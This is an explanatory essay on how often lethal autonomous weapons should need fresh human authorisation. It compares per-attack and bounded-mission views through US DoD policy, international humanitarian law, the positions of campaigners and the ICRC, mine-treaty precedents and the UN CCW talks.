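# How often a lethal autonomous weapon should need fresh human authorisation

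## What re-authorisation is and how its frequency is counted

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Each attack still depends on a human decision, but the person made that decision earlier, perhaps hours earlier, and it covered a period of time and an area rather than the particular target the weapon eventually hits. That decision is an authorisation, which permits the weapon to attack under stated conditions.

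Re-authorisation is a fresh human decision that a weapon must have before it may continue attacking. The authorisation interval is how long the weapon may act on one authorisation before it needs another. Somebody sets this interval for every autonomous weapon, even if only by letting the weapon run until it is out of fuel.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the American push to put AI into weapons has exposed this lack of agreement. The most useful starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the department develops and uses these weapons. It defines an autonomous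 weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the core of this wording has not changed since 2012. It may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The 2023 wording should therefore always be cited with its date.

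The definition depends on what the human does, so a weapon that an operator watches and can override is still autonomous if it needs no operator input to select and engage targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 text explains for the first time that a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive. An operator who fires a missile at the four tanks beside a bridge has chosen the target, but if the operator sends a weapon out to look for tanks, the weapon picks the target.

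### One authorisation, from launch to expiry

A loitering weapon is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search a five-by-ten-kilometre rectangle of countryside for armoured vehicles, with a limit of two hours. Under the US definition, this weapon is autonomous because the commander has specified a class of target rather than a particular vehicle.

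The commander's authorisation relies on three facts, called its premises: reconnaissance has found an enemy tank company in the rectangle, the villagers have left, and the commander's own vehicles are all west of a river. The commander uses these premises to limit the mission to that rectangle, a set two-hour period, one type of target and one engagement. An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target. A mission with limits of this kind is a bounded mission.

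Launch changes the weapon's permission state, which is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. On the way to the search area, the weapon may only fly and navigate. Once it enters that area, it may also search, classify and strike. The software identifies targets by comparing sensor data with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that because the surroundings partly trigger the use of force, a person can decide further in advance than with older weapons, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack. That person will not necessarily know the exact target, place or moment.

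The assumptions behind an authorisation can go out of date during the flight. Thirty-five minutes into the flight, a line of farm trucks brings families back to the village. At minute 70 the enemy crews abandon several of their vehicles, and at minute 100 the commander's own armoured vehicles cross the river. None of this changes the permission state. The authorisation is now stale, meaning that its assumptions no longer hold although nobody has withdrawn it. At minute 110 the weapon finds an armoured vehicle and strikes, entirely within its orders. Had it found nothing, the authorisation would have expired at minute 120. The permission state would then no longer have included striking, and the weapon would have had to land, ditch or disarm.

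### Re-authorisation and supervision

A commander's staff with a video link and a stop button can supervise a weapon, which means watching it with the power to stop it. If they do nothing, a supervised weapon continues, whereas a weapon that needs re-authorisation loses its permission to attack. The supervised weapon would therefore still strike if the operator were distracted or the enemy jammed the radio link, and the other would not.

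American rules focus mostly on the operator's power to stop a weapon. The Department of Defense directive describes an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would go further. It would require systems to allow for supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An operator can use all of these to halt a weapon, but none makes the weapon wait for human approval. The draft would also write into law the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. The directive comes closest to re-authorisation in a clause on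 time and area limits.

Much of the public debate uses a different vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon can strike only on a human command, "on the loop" when it strikes by itself while a person monitors it and can override it, and "out of the loop" when it acts without any human input. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should drop these labels, partly because each depends on where one draws the loop. His example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on it if the loop is only the task of keeping speed and distance, where the driver monitors the system.

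The loitering weapon has the same ambiguity. The commander who chose the area and gave the order is in the loop if the loop covers the whole mission, but on it or out of it if the loop covers only the dive at minute 110. Usage also varies. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous", whereas the US directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous. The plainer problem for measuring frequency is that the labels describe where a person stands in relation to a process, but not when that person last decided anything.

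### Three ways of counting

One can measure the frequency of re-authorisation by counting human decisions per attack, per hour or area, or per change in circumstances. Each measure gives a different result for a loitering weapon.

This case looks closely controlled if authorisations are counted per attack, since one order covered one warhead and one strike. It looks much looser if they are counted by time and area, since that single decision covered nearly two hours and fifty square kilometres. If they are counted by changes in circumstances, there was no human control after launch, because three premises failed and nobody made a decision in response.

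Two variations, each with the same three changes as the original case, show how much the counts can differ. In one, the commander must renew the order every 30 minutes. The commander then makes a new decision 25 minutes after the returning families appear and 20 minutes after the vehicles are abandoned. No new decision covers the commander's own vehicles, because the weapon strikes ten minutes before the next renewal. In the other, the commander launches six identical weapons on a single order. Each has its own rectangle and destroys one vehicle, the last at minute 110.

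| Arrangement | Human decisions per engagement | Longest time on one decision | Area under one decision | Changes followed by a decision before the last strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon, one order at launch | 1 | 110 minutes | 50 km² | 0 of 3 |
| One weapon, order renewed every 30 minutes | 4 | 30 minutes | 50 km² | 2 of 3 |
| Six weapons, one order at launch | 1 for every 6 | 110 minutes | 300 km² | 0 of 3 |

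The single weapon on one order is subject to six times as much human control as the group of six when control is counted by engagements, but the two are equal when it is counted by time or by changes in circumstances. If a rule fixes only one of these numbers, a military could comply with it while human control, counted another way, fell below what the rule's drafters intended.

The table counts engagements rather than attacks because it is disputed whether the six strikes form one attack. Under the law of war, legal duties apply to each attack, which may include several strikes. If the six strikes are one attack, the group of six also has one human decision per attack.

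Most armed drones do not yet raise these problems. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by its camera, involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. When a person picks each target, the weapon operates as semi-autonomous under the US definition, whatever its software could do unaided. In the same analysis, however, CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to software that assigns targets to many drones at once. One order to such software could release far more than six weapons, which would lower the number of authorisations per engagement.

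### The legal duties behind the decision

The main legal reason for wanting a person to decide comes from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the basic duties in attack, which are distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

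Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. The loitering weapon needs to do more than recognise armour, because an armoured vehicle can be an ambulance, or its crew may be trying to surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No common unit measures both the value of destroying a tank and the harm to a family on a truck, so somebody has to weigh them. The weight given to each can also change over time. A tank advancing on a bridge matters a great deal to the battle but may matter very little an hour later, if its crew has abandoned it.

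Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires constant care throughout military operations to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

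This last duty bears most directly on the authorisation interval, because it presupposes that something can become apparent to someone after the decision to attack. Nobody is looking when the trucks arrive at minute 35, which raises the question of whether the law requires somebody to be. Boulanin and colleagues find that the law does not settle in general how much human involvement compliance takes, and they trace the disagreement to two readings. On one reading, the law regulates effects, and a military may use any mixture of people and machines so long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Among other questions, they ask states to answer how far in advance, and from how far away, a person may make those evaluations.

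Some requirements apply on either reading. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, limit its effects as the law requires, and trace those effects to the people responsible. If the situation has changed since the authorisation, the first requirement may no longer be met, because the commander foresaw the weapon's behaviour in the earlier situation.

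### Four factors and four views

The right interval depends on the environment, uncertainty, threat size and time available. The environment covers who else is near the target and how quickly the scene changes. Uncertainty is the extent to which the commander or the software may be wrong about the target, the surroundings or the weapon's own behaviour. Threat size is the harm an enemy threat will do if nobody stops it. Time available runs from the detection of a possible target to the last moment when acting is still useful. For an incoming missile, this may be a matter of seconds.

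The size of a threat is different from the harm the weapon itself does if it errs, and one can be large when the other is small. A missile heading for a crowded port is a large threat, but an interceptor that misses it over open water may hurt no one. A heavy bomb aimed at a lone sniper, who is a small threat, can kill dozens of people if it hits the wrong building.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how often a weapon should need re-authorisation. Some think a person must decide again for every attack. Others think one decision can cover a bounded mission, with a new one required when the weapon reaches the mission's limits. Others would require a new decision whenever doubt about the target or the surroundings rises. And some would settle as much as possible before launch, through design, testing and detailed orders, leaving few or no decisions to make in flight.

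## A new human decision for every attack

The strictest view of re-authorisation is that a person must decide again before each attack. It grew out of the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, coined in 2013. Heather Roff, who began working with Moyes in 2014, recounts this history in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The plainest statement of the rule is in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), where Roff and Moyes argue that an autonomous weapon may not go from one attack to another unless a human orders it to, and that each attack needs its own human legal judgement.

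### From legal duty to fresh order

The case for the rule has four steps:

1. The duties that govern an attack fall on people, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Those people must judge a particular military objective in the circumstances of the moment.
3. They can do this only with information that is still relevant, and information about a battlefield loses relevance as time passes.
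4. A weapon that begins another attack on the old decision does so without any such judgement, so it needs a new human order first.

*Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (Article 36, 2016) bases its legal premises on the Protocol's duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Software cannot owe these duties. When a weapon fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, it runs a process whose results a commander has predicted, and the commander, not the weapon, applies the law. Better software would not affect this argument, because it concerns whom the law binds, not what machines can do.

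The premise about information is practical. Article 36 reasons that, when two environments are equally complex, a weapon that covers more ground or runs for longer is under less control. People and objects come and go in ways the commander could not foresee, and the commander's own intentions may change. Both happen in the earlier example of the loitering weapon, when families drive back to the village and the commander's own vehicles cross the river.

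Proportionality strengthens the case for a new decision at each attack. Human Rights Watch told states in May 2025 that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because the user must determine whether civilian harm is excessive in a complex and rapidly changing environment. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the moral argument that empathy can restrain killing only if people control whom to target and when to fire. It adds that a commander who makes those choices can face direct liability for them. The moral argument is more demanding than the legal one, because legal duties apply to the attack, which may kill several people, while concern for each life taken would seem to require a decision about each person.

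The rule requires a person to judge the attacks, not to press a button for every shot. A person who understands a scene and approves three strikes in it satisfies the rule. Roff and Moyes start from the premise that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not really in control, so answering three prompts without looking would not be enough. Roff has since complained that others misread the idea as a demand for physical control over weapons, and argues that the real difficulty is deciding which tasks a commander may delegate.

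### Why the size of an attack matters

How strict a rule of one decision per attack is depends on how "attack" is defined. Suppose a commander orders a fleet of autonomous weapons to destroy all enemy armour in a province over the coming week. If the whole order counts as one attack, then one legal judgement covers it, and the expected military gain may be large enough to make the total civilian harm look acceptable. During that week, a weapon may hit a broken-down tank next to a full clinic, a strike that no careful commander would have approved by itself.

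Article 36 warns that a large operation could pass the legal test on its broad results while containing individual violations. Roff and Moyes would therefore require human judgement at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels of military planning, and would not accept an order from a higher headquarters as a substitute. They fear that autonomy will widen the concept of an attack, because a weapon that can find every object of one type across a wide area makes it tempting to treat them all as one target. Article 36 adds that this would affect the legal reviews that states carry out before they adopt a weapon. These reviews test the weapon against the rules on attacks, so they become less strict if the weapon widens the meaning of "attack".

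Defining an attack narrowly does not by itself require fresh decisions, however. In a position paper on autonomous weapons (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack. It also holds that each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must assess all possible strikes at launch, across the whole area and period. Under this reading, a weapon that hits three vehicles carries out three attacks without any re-authorisation. The ICRC differs from Roff and Moyes on how much a commander can know at launch. It thinks the commander can foresee enough if the limits are tight, while the strict view holds that the commander must judge again.

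### How long a decision stays timely

Roff and Moyes require that a person start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and that there be some means of timely intervention afterwards. They write that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to hours or days, depending on the technology, the context, the harm the weapon might do by accident, and how people are held accountable.

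A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so this range spans about seventeen orders of magnitude. No human can act at the short end, and the authors accept intervention by another system or process for systems faster than people. At the long end, a decision to destroy an isolated bunker might remain sound for days. The rule thus requires a new decision for each new attack but sets no authorisation interval within an attack.

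In the original example, the loitering weapon made one strike on one order, so the mission meets the requirement of one decision per attack. It fails only the requirement of relevant information, because the order was out of date by the time of the strike.

### Three vehicles in a column, or in three villages

We can test the rule by replacing the single-warhead weapon with an aircraft that carries three small missiles, while keeping the two-hour limit and the fifty-square-kilometre rectangle.

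In one version of the mission, reconnaissance shows three enemy armoured vehicles driving close together along an open road. The commander sends the weapon against that column, and it destroys all three within a minute. The third strike is as lawful as the first, because the road is still empty of civilians and the crews are still fighting. If the commander had to approve each missile separately, he or she would be deciding on the same facts each time. If an attack can include several strikes, these three form one attack, and one authorisation is enough.

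In another version of the example, the background events are the same, but the vehicles are in three villages several kilometres apart. The commander does not know where they are, and the weapon finds them at minutes 20, 60 and 110. At minute 20, the assumptions behind the authorisation still hold. By minute 60, families have been back in the second village for 25 minutes, so somebody should weigh the value of destroying the vehicle against the danger to people in the houses around it. By minute 110, enemy crews have abandoned several vehicles and the commander's own vehicles have crossed the river, so the armoured vehicle in the third village may be empty or friendly. A person who had to decide again before each strike, with a current view of the village, could have noticed all of this.

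Most real cases will fall between the two. If the vehicles are 800 metres apart on a road through farmland, and the weapon strikes them over ten minutes, is that one attack or three? Roff and Moyes concede that the permissible distance and duration are "open questions to some extent". Article 36 poses nearly the same problem, in which a group of fighting vehicles is spread over an ever wider area and the commander understands that area less and less. It accepts that the law alone does not show at what point the commander understands too little.

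The weakest point of this view is that a military that wants fewer decisions can describe its attacks as larger, and the rule provides no measure of size on which to base an objection. Roff and Moyes answer that a requirement of human control should limit how broadly an attack is defined. This is nearly circular, because the amount of control required depends on the size of the attack, which is what the requirement is meant to limit.

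Their argument suggests a way to decide which strikes belong to one attack. If a fresh decision is meant to bring in relevant information, strikes form one attack for as long as the same information supports all of them. By this test, the strikes on the column are one attack and those on the villages are three. The farmland case depends on whether the commander can keep the whole road in view for ten minutes. The test is workable, but it makes the number of decisions depend on how quickly the facts change rather than on a simple count of attacks.

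### Where the choice of target is made

Critics also question whether a human decision is missing. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, describes the choice between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one as a choice between a person deciding live, during the attack, and a person specifying the decision process beforehand in software. Article 36 had already rejected this view, arguing that the law requires case-by-case judgement and that programming the judgement in advance abandons it. The critics are right that a person wrote the rule the weapon follows, but that person knew nothing about the second village at minute 60, so the critics' argument does not refute the premise about information.

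Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a chain of choices. Staff propose candidates, develop and check the intelligence on them, validate them as lawful, rank them and submit them for a commander's approval. Somebody then confirms the target's identity just before the strike. When a commander sends a weapon to look for armoured vehicles, people have made the early choices in this chain and the weapon makes the last one.

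The legal duty to verify a target divides in a similar way. Sari identifies four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. A commander can settle before launch that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. At launch there is no particular object to check, so the duty cannot be completed until the weapon has found one. Proportionality cannot be assessed at launch either, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target whose location is unknown.

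This supports the strict view against the ICRC's, since it means that a decision at launch cannot meet every legal requirement. But Sari denies that a human must meet the remaining ones. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and Sari reads it as leaving open what instruments they use. The French text of the treaty also does not limit "those who plan or decide" to natural persons.

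Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that homes in on radars. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load the radars' signatures. When the weapon matches an emission to one of these signatures, it dives, but it breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The weapon detects the same feature that makes the object a target, so it has little to infer. A weapon that recognises vehicles from learned visual features has to infer more, because those features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts.

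Sari still requires a human decision in many cases. Other things being equal, people must verify the target if they can feasibly do so and would be more reliable than the machine. In the three villages, a commander with a working video link and a stationary target would have to check the target on video. If the link failed or the delay would let the target escape, Sari would let a sufficiently capable weapon proceed as long as the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. Under the strict view, the weapon would still need a new human decision before it could attack.

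The gap narrows again when civilians are nearby. Sari lists three ways to handle proportionality after launch: return the question to a human, automate the weighing, or program the weapon to break off when it detects a risk to civilians. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make this kind of judgement. Without the automated option, either a human decides or there is no strike, which is what Roff and Moyes would prescribe for the second village.

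### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, try to keep the strict rule without applying it where it makes little sense. They propose that the required level of control vary between weapons. Close human control would be the default, and states could relax it only by international agreement, for named weapons and uses. They describe five ways to divide the work between humans and weapons, adapted from a scheme by Noel Sharkey.

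| Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | By agreed exception, for planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen, and for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
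| Software selects and attacks while a person can override it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells |
| Software selects and attacks on goals from the planning stage, with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits of time and space are so tight that the choice is still traceable to a person |

Approving a planned attack is the purest form of re-authorisation. People have already chosen the target, so the operator only has to confirm that no change in the area affects the attack's lawfulness. Overriding is supervision rather than re-authorisation, and the paper accepts it only where the weapon defends against objects and selects no humans as targets.

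The scheme also covers the column and the villages. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of enemy tanks. Each missile picks its own tank, but the human who launched the salvo has made the targeting decision. They reach the opposite conclusion about the Brimstone, a British missile that in one mode searches a "kill box" drawn by the operator, because the operator believes that the box contains valid targets but has not chosen any of them. They call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. An early version with only the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. A weapon that loiters over three villages is further from human choice than the Brimstone, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason for stricter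 control.

The default matters most for weapons that nobody foresaw. Under the ICRC's proposal, as Amoroso and Tamburrini read it, a weapon outside the listed prohibitions may operate autonomously within certain constraints, whereas their own proposal requires close human control until states agree otherwise. States could therefore delay a harmless use for years under their rule, but the rule does not depend on predicting every harmful use.

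Human Rights Watch doubts that weapons allowed under an exception for empty places would be used only there. It says supporters of cluster munitions often claimed that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that had acquired them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Requiring international agreement on each exception would stop a state from declaring its own, but it would not stop a commander from taking a weapon built for the desert into a town. To answer this objection, an exception also needs some technical limit on where the weapon can operate.

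### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

If every engagement is an attack, and every attack needs a person to judge the particular target, then no weapon can meet the rule and still count as autonomous. Critics therefore say the demand amounts to a ban. Sari argues that anyone who says only humans may make the legal assessments must either conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, as a few scholars do, or accept that machines may perform part of the work. The ICRC and most states do not hold that every autonomous weapon is unlawful.

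Supporters of the strict view disagree about whether it requires a ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC said openly in 2016 that only a prohibition could guarantee control over individual attacks. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), which summarises a later paper by Roff, refers more mildly to "serious limitations" on deployment. The campaigners have since moved towards regulation, at least in the UN talks. Article 36 (2025) backs limits on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, which would have little purpose if the weapon had to stop for approval at every target. Human Rights Watch's statement to the UN expert group (2026) welcomes a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations.

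The critics are largely right about weapons that search for their own targets. The strict rule would still allow a salvo against a column that the commander has chosen, but US policy already classes that as semi-autonomous. It would also allow a weapon to search, track and report, as long as it waits for a person's approval before it strikes. It would prevent the weapon from striking anything that no person has yet considered.

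The rule could still be right, since states have banned whole classes of weapon before, but its supporters have to defend its drawbacks, which are greatest when the weapon cannot contact a human. If the enemy jams the radio link over the three villages, the weapon has to bring all three missiles home. The commander loses a lawful target at minute 20, but the weapon also does not fire into an inhabited village at minute 60 or at a possibly friendly vehicle at minute 110.

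## One decision for a mission limited in time, area and targets

On a less strict view, one authorisation can cover several engagements if the commander has limited the mission's time, area and targets in advance. The weapon may attack any target that fits its orders until it reaches one of these limits, and must then stop unless a person authorises more attacks. The United States has adopted a version of this view as policy, and the ICRC recommends a stricter version.

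Supporters of this view also worry about outdated information, so they would limit the mission's duration, area and targets. One order could then cover strikes in three separate villages, but only if the commander could foresee at launch what each strike would involve.

Each limit guards against a different kind of mistake. A time limit restricts how much the situation can change, and an area limit restricts how much ground the commander has to know about. A limit on target types stops the weapon from attacking objects that nobody has assessed. A maximum number of engagements reduces the damage if the other limits fail.

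Time and area limits also multiply each other's effect. The loitering weapon in the earlier example searches fifty square kilometres for two hours, or 100 square-kilometre-hours. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the figure drops to 25. If civilians turn up at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour, a quarter as many will arrive during the search.

The weapon can enforce these limits without a radio link. An onboard clock can end its permission to strike even if the enemy is jamming every frequency, and a counter can do the same after the last permitted engagement. An area limit is less secure, because the weapon has to determine its position and an enemy may falsify satellite navigation signals. A limit on engagements also needs careful wording when one order launches several weapons, because six weapons limited to one engagement each can make six strikes.

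### The American clause on time and area

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires testing, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. Among other things, the weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

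The second option amounts to re-authorisation, with stopping as the default. If the loitering weapon is still tracking a vehicle when its two hours run out, it must break off without striking unless its operator renews the authorisation.

The 2012 edition limited only time. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, writes that the added area limit means the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Scharre also notes that the 2023 edition softened the general requirement from measures that "ensure" the right behaviour to measures that provide sufficient confidence in it.

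The directive also requires senior officials to approve most types of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The clause on missions has no equivalent rule, so a change in circumstances ends an authorisation only if the commander chose constraints that depend on those circumstances.

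### What the clause leaves open

The clause sets no numerical limits. Two hours over fifty square kilometres would satisfy it, and so would a month over a province if the commander intended that and the weapon could reliably keep to it. The clause limits when and where engagements take place but not how many there may be. It also doesn't define "operator input", so an operator who presses a key without looking at the target area has arguably provided it, although the directive separately requires operators to act with appropriate care and under the law of war.

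The directive does not apply to mines, which can wait for a target far longer than any loitering weapon can fly. But the United States is a party to a treaty that limits how long some mines may remain active.

The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The requirement on time and area still applies in both cases, but fewer senior officials check whether the limits make sense. Scharre points out that the 2023 edition also dropped a condition that people be located with certain defensive weapons, where they could shut the weapons down by hand.

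The June 2026 memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed by the end of September. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 wording is still the best guide to American policy.

The absence of numbers is deliberate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from a law-of-war centre at West Point, explains that the United States has long opposed any fixed threshold for human control. The United States argues that a single standard would be arbitrary across so many weapons, missions and environments, and would restrict its forces when they fought enemies who ignored it. In the article's example, a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a loitering weapon in a city.

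This is a good argument against setting one number for every weapon, but it does not show that an individual order can do without a number. A policy could let commanders choose the limits but require them to write down a maximum duration, area and number of engagements before launch. Investigators could then compare what the weapon did with what the commander had authorised, which is hard to do when the limits were never written down.

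### Which limits to set

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gives the fullest list of possible limits. It divides controls on an autonomous weapon into three groups. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and the time and area in which it may operate. Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones. Controls on how people interact with the weapon include supervision and the power to intervene or switch it off.

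The ICRC's position paper builds on this approach with limits on duration, area, scale, target type and situation of use. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are not sufficiently predictable. A commander could satisfy the American clause with a mission that the ICRC would prohibit, such as a two-hour search for armoured vehicles among inhabited villages.

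The table applies these limits to the original loitering weapon.

| Limit | In the example | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two hours | Slow changes in the situation | Families return after 35 minutes |
| Area | Five by ten kilometres | Attacks on ground the commander has not studied | The commander's own vehicles drive into it |
| Target type | Armoured vehicles | Attacks on other kinds of object | An abandoned vehicle still matches the profile |
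| Number of engagements | One | Repeated errors | The only strike hits the wrong vehicle |
| Situation | No civilians in the villages | Harm to civilians | Nobody checks whether the villages are still empty |

The limit on situation differs from the others because it directly concerns one of the assumptions behind the authorisation. The weapon can measure time, position and the number of strikes with simple equipment, but a person or a sensor has to observe the villages to check that they are still empty.

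All of these limits depend on people knowing how the weapon will behave within them. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft ban on weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It linked this ban to a separate requirement that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If a weapon might mistake a tractor for a tank, a two-hour limit restricts how long it can make that mistake but does not make the mistake less likely.

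### How much power to intervene the law requires

A commander may set sensible limits and then lose contact with the weapon. Whether the mission is still lawful depends partly on the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks.

That duty cannot require that every weapon be stoppable at every moment. A gun crew cannot recall a shell in flight, yet the law of war does not prohibit artillery. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so conditions at the target have little time to change. The loitering weapon can attack almost two hours after launch, which is long enough for a village to fill with people.

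The duty to take precautions also applies to the choice of weapon. A long mission without contact is harder to justify if the commander could have used a weapon with a working communications link, or launched the same weapon later for a shorter search. The less chance there is to intervene, the tighter the other limits should be, though the law does not specify how tight.

Governments describe this requirement differently. The Lieber Institute article interprets the American standard as requiring commanders and operators to be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. Türkiye told the UN talks in September 2026 that references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript. The two positions are compatible, because a commander can have the power to intervene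 without using it continuously. Neither position specifies how long a weapon may operate after that power is lost.

### The numbers that states set for mines

States have set time limits on unsupervised weapons before. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid naval mines, and some broke loose and sank merchant ships. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within one hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke free.

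The one-hour limit was meant to protect peaceful shipping from mines that nobody could control any longer. A navy could still use drifting mines briefly, for instance against a pursuing ship, but could not leave them to float into trade routes for months. The hour begins when the navy stops controlling the mine, not when the mine enters the water. A similar rule for an autonomous weapon would start the time limit when the radio link failed, so the weapon could keep working while in contact with its operator but would have to stop soon after losing contact.

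Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, sets much longer periods. When aircraft, artillery or similar systems scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance, at least 90 per cent of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

These numbers were meant to reduce the danger to civilians who return to farms and roads after the fighting has moved on. During those 30 days, a mine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as evidence that a decision to attack stays sound for that long, or to use it as an authorisation interval. Much of the world has rejected the compromise and joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

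The mine rules are still useful as models for drafting. Amended Protocol II pairs each deadline with a permitted failure rate, which engineers can test. The American directive's "sufficient confidence" has no such figure. The Protocol also lets an army hand-lay anti-personnel mines without self-destruction features, but only if they are in a marked area that soldiers monitor and fence off to keep civilians out.

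For scattered anti-vehicle mines, however, the Protocol sets no number of days. It requires them, as far as feasible, to have mechanisms that stop them working once they no longer serve their military purpose. States agreed on figures for one kind of mine but not another in the same treaty, which suggests that they are unlikely to agree on a common figure for all autonomous weapons.

### Where the UN talks stand

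Amended Protocol II belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. UN talks on autonomous weapons have also been held under the convention. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), came close to the bounded-mission view, referring to limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

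The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to governments later that month, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch said the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also contains measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In his summary, he mentioned no maximum duration or area.

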